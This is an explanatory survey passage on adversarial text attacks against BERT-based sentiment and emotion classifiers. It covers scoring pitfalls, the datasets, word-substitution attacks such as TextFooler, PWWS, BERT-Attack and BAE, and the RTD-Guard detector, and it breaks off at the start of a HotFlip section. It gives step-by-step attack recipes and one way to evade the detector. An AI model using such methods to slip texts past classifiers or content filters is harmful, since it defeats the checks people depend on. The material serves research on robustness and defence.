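# Text attacks on sentiment and emotion classifiers: word substitution, gradient flips, particle swarm search and character edits compared

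## What a text attack is and how it is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one class from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "anger" or "joy" for a message. A text attack makes small edits to the writing until the classifier changes its answer, although a human reader would still give the old one. The edited text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, gives a typical example. The victim was a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. It rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the rating to negative, with 100% confidence.

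Researchers build text attacks to find weaknesses in classifiers and, often, to retrain the classifiers on the edited texts. They often compare new methods against four families of attack. Word-substitution attacks swap words for synonyms or for words that a language model proposes. Gradient attacks use the target classifier's gradients to choose which character or word to flip. Particle swarm attacks explore many combinations of replacements at once, and character attacks make edits that look like typing errors. Published success rates for the same attack differ widely, partly because researchers set up and score their experiments differently.

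### Why image methods do not carry over

The idea came from image recognition, and so did the usual definition. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, state it for a classifier F that maps an input x to its correct label y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

F(x) = y, F(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ < ε

where ε is a bound so small that nobody notices the change. For a photograph this works well. Every pixel is a number, the attacker can shift all of them by a trace, and the gradient (the derivatives of the classifier's error with respect to each input number) gives the direction of the shift.

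Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot move "charming" one per cent of the way towards "dull". A classifier turns each word into a vector, called an embedding, which an attacker can push along the gradient, but the resulting point generally corresponds to no word. Rounding to the nearest real word does not solve the problem, because neighbours in an ordinary embedding space include antonyms such as "fast" and "slow", as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. According to Huq and Pervin, an early text attack from 2016 picked its replacement words at random, and the sentences kept neither their meaning nor their grammar. *SEP-Attack* (2026) lists tokenisation as a further obstacle. Two models may split the same sentence into different units, so a change computed on one model's units may have no counterpart in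 the other's.

In text "any edit is visible", as Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) write in *destroR*. The bound on ‖δ‖ therefore has no direct equivalent, and the definition must instead require that the correct answer stay the same after the edit. That is a judgement about meaning, which no norm can compute. Researchers use substitutes for this judgement, and these cause much of the difficulty in comparing text attacks.

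### A worked sentence

A hypothetical two-class classifier gives the sentence "it's a charming and often affecting journey" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "charming" lowers the probability by 0.35, to 0.55, and deleting "affecting" instead lowers it by 0.20, to 0.70. Deleting any other word lowers it by less than 0.03.

These drops rank "charming" as the most important word and "affecting" as the second, with the rest far behind. Neither deletion alone flips the label, which requires a probability below 0.50. Deleting both words would lower the probability to 0.35 if the two effects added up, but in a neural network they may not. The drops also don't show which replacement word an attacker should use. "Delightful" might leave the probability at 0.90, while an equally harmless-looking word lowers it to 0.40.

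### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The goal function defines when the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, so the attacker tries to lower the score of the correct one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and tries to raise its score. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are equivalent. In the "charming journey" example, the goal is a positive probability below 0.50.

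Constraints rule out edits that would spoil the text. An attacker may forbid changes to stopwords such as "a" and "and", cap the number of changed words, require each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, or require the sentence to stay close to the original by some numerical measure. The transformation produces the candidate set, which contains the replacements that the attack may try at a given position. Candidates for "charming" could include "delightful" and "pleasant" or, in a character attack, "chamring". Roth and colleagues regarded how best to build this set as an open problem.

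The search method determines which positions to change and which candidates to combine. An attack needs one because each additional word multiplies the number of possible versions. If each of the seven words in the example had fifty candidates and could also stay unchanged, the sentence would have 51⁷ versions, or about 900 billion. A greedy search skips nearly all of them by taking the words in order of importance and fixing its choice for each before moving to the next. A beam search keeps several partly edited versions at each step, and a particle swarm keeps a population of them.

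Breaking attacks into parts matters when ranking them, because two attacks with different names may differ in only one part. In Morris and colleagues' versions, BAE and BERT-Attack both take candidate words from BERT (up to 50 and 48, respectively) and both search greedily by importance. But BAE must keep a similarity to the original of at least about 0.94 over a 15-word window, while BERT-Attack needs only 0.2 over the whole text and can change at most 40% of the words. If BERT-Attack flips more labels, we can hardly credit its candidates or search until we rule out the looser similarity constraint as the cause.

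### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients. A score-based attacker (they use the term "soft-label") sees only the probability of each class. A hard-label attacker sees only the final class, which is much less information. In the worked sentence, a hard-label attacker who deletes the words one at a time gets "positive" all seven times and so cannot rank the words by importance.

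An attacker with limited access to the victim model can also train or borrow a surrogate model, attack that, and hope that the altered texts also fool the victim. *No Query, No Access* (2025) presents an extreme version of this approach, which starts from the victim texts alone.

The table compares the four attack families by the unit of text they edit and how much access to the classifier they need. The search methods come from Morris and colleagues' versions of the attacks.

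| Family | Attack | Unit edited | Access needed | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | BAE | Words | Class probabilities | Greedy, by importance |
| Gradient flips | HotFlip | Characters or words | Gradients | Beam search |
| Particle swarm | SememePSO | Words | Class probabilities | Particle swarm |
| Character edits | DeepWordBug | Characters | Class probabilities | Greedy, by importance |
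| Character edits | TextBugger | Characters and words | Gradients or class probabilities | Greedy, by importance |

TextBugger's creators described a white-box and a black-box version, so Ahmed and colleagues list it under both. Morris and colleagues implement the black-box version, while Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, class TextBugger as white-box. Two results under the name "TextBugger" may therefore come from attackers with quite different access to the model.

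### Success rate and its denominator

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label changes. This leaves open what to do with texts that the victim already gets wrong. Ahmed and colleagues leave them out:

ASR = (texts right before the attack and wrong after it) / (texts right before the attack)

Their program marks every other text as a misprediction and skips it. In their experiments on large language models, Wang, Liang and colleagues instead count an attack as successful whenever the edit changes the victim's label, whatever the true label is. An attack therefore succeeds even if the victim first mislabels a review as "very positive" and then, after the edit, correctly labels it "positive".

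An invented example shows how much the count can vary. Suppose an attack flips 60% of the texts that a classifier gets right, and is run on the same 100 texts against two classifiers. It flips 33 texts against a weak classifier that gets 55 right, and 54 against a strong one that gets 90 right.

| Way of counting | Weak classifier (55 right, 33 flipped) | Strong classifier (90 right, 54 flipped) |
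|---|---:|---:|
| Flipped, out of those right before | 60% | 60% |
| Flipped, out of all texts | 33% | 54% |
| Wrong after the attack, out of all texts | 78% | 64% |

The two classifiers look equally fragile in the first line. The strong one looks worse in the second and the weak one looks worse in the third, though the attack did the same thing in every line. The third line counts errors that the classifier would have made anyway as successful attacks.

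Real figures behave the same way. Morris and colleagues trained a small neural network on 3,000 film-review sentences with two classes. Its accuracy was 77.30% before any attack and 25.51% under BAE. One can report this as a success rate of 52% (the fall in accuracy, out of all texts), 67% (the same fall, out of the texts first right) or 74% (all texts wrong at the end). The conversion is useful where authors print only accuracies:

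ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy before)

where ASR has its first meaning, with the misclassified texts left out.

Some classifiers return several labels for one text, and for these Wang, Liang and colleagues define a label intersection attack success rate, or LI-ASR. Let L be the set of labels before the attack and L′ the set after it. Then

LI-ASR = 1 − average of |L ∩ L′| / |L|

where the bars count the labels in a set and the average runs over all texts. If a message first gets "joy", "surprise" and "love", and after the edit only "joy", the attack has removed two of three labels and scores 0.67 on that text. New labels earn nothing so long as the old ones remain. An LI-ASR of 30% is thus an average share of labels removed. It does not mean that the attack succeeded on 30% of the texts, and it does not belong in one column with ordinary success rates.

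### Size of the edit, similarity and queries

A success rate means little without a measure of how far the attack had to go. The simplest is the perturbation rate:

perturbation rate = (words changed) / (words in the text)

averaged over texts. One replacement in the charming journey gives 1/7, or 14%, and two give 29%. A character attack that alters a single letter of "charming" has also changed one word in seven, although a reader may find the damage much smaller, or at any rate different in kind. On short texts the rate moves in large steps, so that a rule such as "at most 10% of words" would forbid any edit to this sentence.

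For closeness of meaning, authors run the original and the edited text through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. With u and v for the two vectors, the semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(x, x′) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Wang, Xiao and colleagues accept an edited text only if its cosine reaches a threshold, and they assume that such a text keeps its true label. This relies on the encoder giving high cosines to texts with similar meanings, which the formula doesn't guarantee and human readers have to check. Thresholds also don't transfer between encoders. Ahmed and colleagues require 0.7 from LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, while Wang, Liang and colleagues require 0.94 using vectors from a model called T5, but the second rule is not necessarily stricter.

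Cost is the mean number of queries, where a query is one call to the victim:

mean queries = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

with qᵢ the number of calls that the attack spends on text i. Ranking the words of the charming journey takes eight: one for the original and one for each deletion. The attacker has not yet tried a single replacement, and testing fifty candidates for "charming" could add fifty more. Queries cost money and raise the risk of detection, so many experiments set a query budget, a largest number of calls per text.

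Authors can also choose what to include in the mean number of queries. A search normally stops as soon as it succeeds, so failed attacks tend to be the long ones, and leaving them out makes an attack appear to need fewer queries. The mean can also miss work done in advance. Wang, Liang and colleagues report one query per text for the basic version of their attack, but they first query the victim on a set of 50 texts to obtain labels for training a surrogate. These initial queries are negligible when spread over thousands of texts, but they make up most of the total for an attacker who has only ten texts to get past a filter.

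### SST-5 and Emotion

SST-5 consists of single sentences from film reviews, each graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, used a parser to split them into 215,154 phrases, and had three people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate each phrase. The raters used a slider with 25 positions and seven named marks. Most raters seldom chose the two extreme marks, so the researchers merged the two strongest marks on each side, leaving five classes. The dataset has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for development and 2,210 for testing.

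The five-way task is hard, and most of the systems that Socher and colleagues tested on whole sentences scored between 40% and 46%. Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method, scored 41.0%, and their own network scored highest at 45.7%. (Their headline figure of 80.7% covers all phrases, including short fragments, many of them neutral.) The same network reached 85.4% when it only had to tell positive from negative, with neutral sentences removed. Part of the gap is due to chance, since guessing gives 50% on the easier task and 20% on the harder one, but neighbouring grades are also hard to tell apart. These results date from 2013, before BERT and the other transformer models that most of the later attacks target.

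The fine distinctions between SST-5's five grades make it easier for an attack to succeed. An untargeted goal counts any change of label as a full success, so a slip from "positive" to "very positive" scores the same as a fall to "very negative". Because the slider marks were merged, "positive" in SST-5 corresponds roughly to what raters saw as "somewhat positive", and "very positive" to their "positive" and above. Three raters could easily disagree about which of the two labels a sentence deserves. Suppose that a classifier gives a sentence 0.46 for "positive" and 0.44 for "very positive". An edit that shifts just over 0.01 of probability from the first to the second flips the label, though the review remains as favourable as before. A plain success rate on SST-5 should therefore not be read as the share of reviews whose sentiment the attack reversed. An evaluation could instead require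 the label to cross neutral, or number the grades from 1 to 5 and report the average shift.

Emotion is a dataset of Twitter messages in six classes: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. The version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has 16,000 messages for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. A typical entry, labeled sadness, begins "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself".

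The dataset's labels come from hashtags, not human annotators. For *CARER*, the work behind the dataset, Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected tweets through 339 hashtags and took each tweet's emotion label from the hashtag at its end, so #depressed and #grief stood for sadness and #mad for anger. This method yields hundreds of thousands of examples with little effort, but a reader may be unable to infer the writer's tag from the words. For example, one of the paper's test texts, "Damn what a night", is labelled joy. With such a text, it is unclear what it would mean for an edit to preserve the answer a reader would give. The paper also lists eight emotions that do not include "love", one of the dataset's labels.

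For that reason, the accuracies in *CARER* do not apply to the 2,000 test messages. Saravia and colleagues reached 81% on their own six-emotion set, which has disgust in place of love, and the systems they compared theirs with ranged from 53% to 69%. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) gives pre-attack accuracies of 97% for a BERT classifier and 93% for TextCNN, a smaller network, on the six-class version of 20,000 messages.

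Before any attack, a victim model may misclassify 3% to 7% of the texts in Emotion, while the best system of 2013 misclassified 54% of those in SST-5. How the score treats these initial errors hardly matters when there are so few of them, as on Emotion. If a model is 95% accurate and an attack flips 60% of the texts it classified correctly, the attack scores 60% when measured over those texts, 57% over all texts, and 62% over all texts if the initial errors also count as successes. At 45.7% accuracy, the same attack scores 60%, 27% and 82%.

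## Replacing words: synonym lists and masked language models

Most word-substitution attacks follow the same greedy procedure and differ mainly in where they find replacement words. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) described a version that BAE later reused almost unchanged. Their attack, TextFooler, needs only the victim model's class probabilities.

### The greedy recipe

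1. Query the victim on the original text and on n copies, each with one word deleted. Rank the words by how far their deletion lowers the probability of the correct label.
2. Skip the stopwords, take the highest-ranked word that is left, and collect up to K candidates for it.
3. Discard candidates that fail the filters, for instance because they are a different part of speech or move the sentence vector too far.
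4. Put each surviving candidate into the text and query the victim. If any of them flip the label, keep the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and go on to the next word. The attack fails when no words remain.

Jin and colleagues add a bonus in the ranking for words whose deletion already changes the label. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the victim gives to the correct label Y of a text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is normally

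I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

but if the deletion changes the label to Z, it becomes

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two classes, the bonus never changes the order, because the words that flip the label already have the largest drops. It can move a word up the list when there are more classes, as in SST-5 (five) and Emotion (six).

If the attack tries m positions, its cost is at most

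queries = 1 + n + mK

In "it's a charming and often affecting journey", deletion ranked "charming" first and "affecting" second. Suppose K is 50, and 30 candidates for "charming" and 20 for "affecting" pass the filters. The attack might run as follows, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Positive probability | Queries so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score the original | 0.90 | 1 |
| Delete each of the seven words in turn | 0.55 at the lowest | 8 |
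| Try 30 candidates for "charming", keep "sweet" | 0.58 | 38 |
| Try 20 candidates for "affecting", keep "touching" | 0.46 | 58 |

The label flips after 58 queries, out of a maximum of 108 for two positions. If "strange" had also flipped the label and lowered the probability to 0.31, the attack would still keep "touching" if the sentence with "touching" were closer to the original, because the size of the drop doesn't matter once the label has changed.

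Measured query counts are of the same order. Against a BERT classifier on MR, a set of two-class film-review sentences averaging 20 words, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per text. Ranking the words takes about 21 of these, and the rest test candidate replacements. On full IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, it used 1,134. A strict filter reduces the number of queries at each position but can raise the total, because the search has to continue for longer. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity filter on MR, the average fell from 166 queries to 131, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

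### WordNet synonyms and weighted saliency

The oldest source of candidate replacements is a dictionary. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words grouped by meaning. They replace names and other named entities with the most frequent entity of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class.

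Their attack, PWWS, also orders the words differently. It replaces each word with a marker for "unknown word" and calls the resulting drop in probability the word's saliency, Sᵢ. It then tests every synonym of every word and records the largest drop that any synonym of word i achieves, ΔPᵢ. The score that fixes the order is

Hᵢ = φᵢ · ΔPᵢ, with φᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

and the attack makes the replacements from the highest score downwards until the label flips.

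Suppose the saliencies are the drops from the "charming journey" example, 0.35 for "charming" and 0.20 for "affecting", and assume 0.02 for each of the other five words. The weights φ are then 0.183 for "charming", 0.158 for "affecting" and 0.132 for each of the others. If the best synonym of "charming" lowers the probability by 0.15 and the best synonym of "affecting" lowers it by 0.25, the scores are 0.027 and 0.039, so PWWS replaces "affecting" first, whereas TextFooler would begin with "charming". The weights differ little because saliencies are differences between probabilities, and the exponentials of such small numbers are close together. In practice, the order therefore depends mostly on the measured effect of the synonyms.

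Gathering that knowledge takes extra queries. If four words in the sentence have ten synonyms each, PWWS makes 48 queries before its first replacement, whereas the recipe above would have made 18 by the time it finished with its first word and might already have stopped.

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS against simpler attacks that used the same WordNet synonyms. Before any attack, a convolutional network had 86.55% accuracy on IMDB. Replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms lowered this to 45.36%. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word, while working from the start of the review to the end, lowered it to 10.00%. Ordering the words by saliency alone gave 9.64%, and PWWS gave 5.50%. Most of the damage came from the choice of synonym. PWWS's ordering mainly reduced the number of words changed. It replaced 3.81% of the words, against about 15% for the attack in reading order.

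When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy on MR under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Their result seems opposed to that of Ren and colleagues because they held the share of changed words fixed, while Ren and colleagues let each attack run until the label changed. The order in which words are chosen matters much more when an attacker may change only three words than when the limit is thirty.

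One published PWWS example also shows how loosely the entity rule preserves meaning. The attack changed the classifier's prediction for a negative IMDB review to positive with a single edit that put the number 7 into the reviewer's score of "1/10". The rest of the review is still plainly hostile, but the edit changed its only numerical rating.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, object to fixing the replacement order in advance, since the first and third words on the list may work better together than the first and second. They kept the WordNet synonyms but chose each further word by how well it worked with the replacements already made. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the mean number of replaced words fell from 8.63 to 4.50, while the success rate rose slightly, from 94.60% to 95.58%.

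### Neighbours among word vectors

TextFooler selects up to 50 candidate replacements for a word from its nearest neighbours in a vector space, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Antonyms lie close together in ordinary embedding spaces, so Jin and colleagues use counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms apart.

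A word has the same neighbours in every sentence, so an attacker can compute the lists once and store them, as *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) does for speed. For the same reason, the lists mix a word's senses. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is a neighbour of "show" in a sense that the sentence does not use, and it also makes the sentence ungrammatical.

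The filters catch some of these errors. TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech, then compares sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the USE filter was on and with "diction" when it was off.

Even so, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, with 16.7% of the words changed, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, with 6.1% changed. These are success rates of 87% and 85% by the conversion given earlier. The accuracy of a recurrent network without BERT's pre-training fell even further on MR, from 80.7% to 3.1%.

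### Candidates from a masked language model

A masked language model such as BERT predicts a blanked-out word from the words around it, so it can supply replacements that fit the sentence. Roth and colleagues note that it also seldom proposes rare words, which readers tend to find suspicious. However, it needs more memory and time than a stored synonym list, and its proposals for one text can't be reused for another.

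*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. To generate candidates, though, it leaves the word in place and gives BERT the whole original sentence, because masking the word loses information. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. With "cat" left in, BERT's predictions for that position should stay closer to it. This also produces candidates for every position in one pass through BERT, whereas masking requires a new pass for each word.

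BERT splits rare words into pieces. For these words, Li and colleagues combine the top K predictions for each piece, score the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a string is under the language model, and keep the K with the lowest perplexity. The number of combinations grows fast with the number of pieces. With K at 48, the value one of the method's creators reported to TextAttack, a word in three pieces has 48³, or about 110,000. Scoring them takes computing time but no queries to the victim. TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* sorts the combinations by perplexity but mistakenly discards the sorted list, so it keeps the first ones generated, most of which differ only in the last piece.

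On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6%. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words (4.4% against 6.1%) and used fewer queries (454 against 1,134), at the same reported similarity of 0.86. Ranking the words in texts of this length takes about 216 queries, so BERT-Attack used almost half its queries before trying any replacements.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes a trade-off between the two methods. Counter-fitted vectors tend to give synonyms that may read badly in context, while a masked language model gives words that read well but may change the meaning. Researchers have not agreed that masked models, the newer method, are better. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that handle images and text together, goes back to counter-fitted vectors because masked-model candidates can be inconsistent in meaning.

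### BAE and its four modes

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. It then replaces a word with a mask and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillings as candidates. The attack can also insert words by placing the mask between two existing ones, which gives it four modes. The example edits in the table are invented.

| Mode | What it does at each position | Possible edit |
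|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | Replaces the word | it's a pleasant and often affecting journey |
| BAE-I | Inserts a word to its left or right | it's a quietly charming and often affecting journey |
| BAE-R/I | Replaces or inserts | either of the above |
| BAE-R+I | Replaces, then inserts | it's a quietly pleasant and often affecting journey |

In every mode, BAE drops stopwords from the predicted words and requires a USE similarity of at least 0.8. Replacements must also keep the original part of speech, a test that doesn't apply to inserted words. For sentiment tasks, Garg and Ramakrishnan also use counter-fitted vectors to filter out antonyms. BAE then chooses among the remaining candidates using steps 4 and 5 of the recipe. If several flip the label, it keeps the one with the highest USE similarity; otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. Replacement alone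 takes up to 50 queries per position. BAE-R+I tests a second set of candidates after the first, which raises the maximum to 100, or to 150 if it tries both sides of the word.

The similarity filter is weaker than "at least 0.8" suggests. According to notes in TextAttack's code, based on correspondence with one of BAE's creators, the original program compared only a 15-word window around the edit. It compared each new version with the previous one, so a text could drift a little further from the original at every step. For texts shorter than the window, the threshold was 0.1, which lets almost everything through. The charming journey example has only seven words, so the filter would have rejected almost no changes to it.

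Later users of "BAE" have often run a variant of the published method. TextAttack implements only BAE-R. It compares each altered version with the original text, skips the similarity check for short texts, and has no antonym filter. OpenAttack, another library of attacks, stops at the first candidate that flips the label instead of looking for the most similar one, which saves queries but lowers quality somewhat. It abandons an attack once it has changed more than about a fifth of the words. To rank words, it inserts an unknown-word marker after each one, whereas the published method deletes the word.

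### BAE's own results

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested attacks on three classifiers (a convolutional network, a recurrent LSTM network and BERT) using seven datasets, four of them for sentiment. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on the sentiment datasets under each attack, with the mean USE similarity in brackets.

| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
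| Amazon | 96.0 | 30.0 (0.787) | 36.0 (0.772) | 20.0 (0.922) | 11.0 (0.899) | 14.0 (0.830) |
| Yelp | 95.0 | 27.0 (0.833) | 31.0 (0.856) | 25.0 (0.936) | 16.0 (0.916) | 12.0 (0.871) |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 32.0 (0.877) | 46.0 (0.835) | 31.0 (0.929) | 22.0 (0.909) | 16.0 (0.856) |
| MR | 85.3 | 30.7 (0.902) | 44.1 (0.871) | 32.1 (0.958) | 20.3 (0.941) | 19.2 (0.917) |

BAE beat TextFooler overall, but its advantage came from insertions. In plain replacement, the mode most later comparisons use, it did worse than TextFooler on all four sets. On MR, the accuracies convert to success rates of 48% for BAE-R, 64% for TextFooler and 77% for BAE-R+I. Garg and Ramakrishnan write that all BAE modes had higher similarity than TextFooler across models and datasets, but their figures contradict this for BAE-R against BERT on Amazon, IMDB and MR. Against the LSTM on MR, TextFooler and BAE-R did about equally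 well, cutting accuracy from 81.2% to 25.5% and 24.2% respectively.

Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE-R is less effective against BERT because the attacking model and the victim started from the same parameters, so BERT's substitutes hardly affect a classifier built on BERT. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also used BERT's substitutes against BERT and did better than TextFooler. They left the original word in BERT's input and set different similarity limits, and either change could account for the difference in results.

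The results on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB also call for some caution because each test set had only 100 texts. The six-point gap between TextFooler and BAE-R on Amazon is therefore a difference of six reviews. The MR results are more reliable because they come from 1,067 texts. "IMDB" here means single sentences of about 18 words, while Jin and colleagues attacked full IMDB reviews of 215 words. In four of the seven datasets, the average text was shorter than the 15-word window, so the similarity filter was nearly off for a typical text. The Amazon results support this, since the mean similarity for BAE-R is below the supposed minimum of 0.8.

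Insertion also succeeds on some sentences where replacement fails. For 24.3% of the MR test sentences, BAE-R/I fooled BERT and BAE-R did not. Replacement contributed too, since BAE-R/I succeeded where BAE-I did not for 12.9% of the sentences. The high similarity scores for insertion should be discounted slightly, because an edit that keeps every original word tends to leave the sentence vector close to where it was, whatever the new word does to the meaning. Human raters also found BAE-R's texts more natural than those of BAE-R+I, despite BAE-R's lower similarity scores.

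### Opposites that fit the sentence

Masked language models can propose replacements that reverse a text's sentiment, which is a problem when attacking sentiment classifiers. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "the food was good". If the last word is masked, BERT may well propose "bad". Both words are adjectives, so the part-of-speech filter allows the change. The new sentence is fluent and shares most of its words with the original, but it is a negative review, so a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

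The greedy search makes this worse because it picks the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most. The better the victim classifies sentiment, the more the search favours words that really change the sentiment. If "dull" gets through the filters as a replacement for "charming", it will probably lower the "positive" score more than any harmless synonym, and the attack will be counted as a success at the first position. This is less of a problem for topic classifiers, since swapping "good" for "bad" rarely turns a sports report into business news.

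Both BAE and BERT-Attack therefore remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, though Li and colleagues concede that some still get through. TextAttack's candidate generator checks whether a proposed replacement is a single word and whether it is punctuation, but not whether it is an antonym. TextAttack's version of BAE adds no antonym check later and skips the similarity check on short texts, so its success rates on short reviews may include a fair number of substitutions that actually reverse the review's sentiment.

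An antonym list would not solve the problem on finer scales. One of BAE's examples changes "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", but "decent" is not an antonym of "great". In a two-class task the edited sentence is still positive, so BERT's change to negative is an error. In SST-5 the same edit could reasonably move a sentence from "very positive" to "positive", and a victim model that changed its prediction in the same way would be correct.

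The Emotion dataset poses a further difficulty because its classes are not pairs of opposites. In "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself", a masked model could replace "sad" with "angry", "scared" or "happy". An antonym filter should stop "happy", but it would let through "angry", which belongs to another class but is not the opposite of "sad". A filter suited to this dataset would have to reject every word that names a different emotion, and none of these attacks does this.

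### Detecting replaced words

Whatever their source, replacement words leave traces that a defender can look for. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, published a detector in March 2026 that borrows a skill from the training of ELECTRA, a language model related to BERT. In that training, a generator fills in masked positions in a text, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell for each token whether it is original or a replacement. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) RTD-Guard uses the finished discriminator without further training:

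1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the victim on the text before and after masking, and squares the change in the probability of the class that the victim first predicted.
4. It flags the text as an attack if the result exceeds 0.09, that is, if the probability has moved by more than 0.3.

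The idea is that an adversarial label usually depends on a few carefully chosen words and changes when they are masked, while the label of an ordinary text depends on more of its words. In one example, an attack had changed "fraud squad chief" in a technology story to "hoax battalion leiter", and the victim classifier relabelled the story as world news. Masking restored the technology label with a probability of 0.96, even though one mask covered a "chief" elsewhere in the story that the attack had not changed.

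Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on meaning and grammar. The victim model was BERT, tested on the news dataset AG News and on IMDB and Yelp reviews. The table gives results on AG News as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance, in per cent, that a detector scores a random attacked text higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50 is equivalent to guessing. The perplexity detector looks for texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a low probability. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks how the victim model's output changes.

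| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 88.6 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| FGWS | 84.2 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |

The first two rows give unexpected support to the case for masked-model candidates. BAE's words are neither improbable nor rare enough for the older detectors to find them reliably, whereas TextFooler's and PWWS's often are. RTD-Guard catches BAE almost as easily as the others, which makes sense because ELECTRA's discriminator was trained on replacements from a masked language model. It needs a large discriminator to do this. With a threshold that flags 10% of clean AG News texts, the large version caught 98.1% of BAE's texts and the smallest caught 90.9%, while for TextFooler the rates were 97.5% and 96.1%.

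RTD-Guard's AUC for detecting BAE texts was 98.1 on IMDB and 98.3 on Yelp. It scored below another detector in only one of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. On TF-adj texts from IMDB, it reached 96.5, while a detector with access to the victim's internal features reached 98.0. RTD-Guard checked 2,444 texts in 35.3 seconds, while a detector that queries the victim once for every word took 384.1 seconds.

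These figures do not transfer easily to SST-5 or Emotion. The median lengths of the test texts were 44 words on AG News, 161 on IMDB and 152 on Yelp, so masking five words removes little of the text. Five masks could remove a quarter of a 20-word film-review sentence, and five of the seven words in the "charming journey" example. The predicted label might then change as easily for a clean text as for an attacked one. Fewer masks might help, but that would need to be tested on short texts.

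When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming messages are attacks. A detector that catches 98% of attacks and flags 10% of clean texts raises 98 correct alarms and 990 false ones. The attacks in the benchmark also targeted BERT alone, with no detector in place. ELECTRA is free to download, so an attacker who expects RTD-Guard could add a filter to the greedy recipe that discards every candidate the discriminator marks as a replacement.

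## Flipping tokens by gradient: HotFlip

Word-substitution attacks query the victim model once for every candidate they test. An attacker who has the model itself can avoid most of these queries, because a single gradient estimates the effect of every possible replacement at every position. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) based the attack in *HotFlip* on this estimate. They designed it for classifiers that read text one character at a time and also tried it on one that reads whole words. Here, a token is whichever unit the classifier reads, either a character or a word.

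### A flip written as a vector

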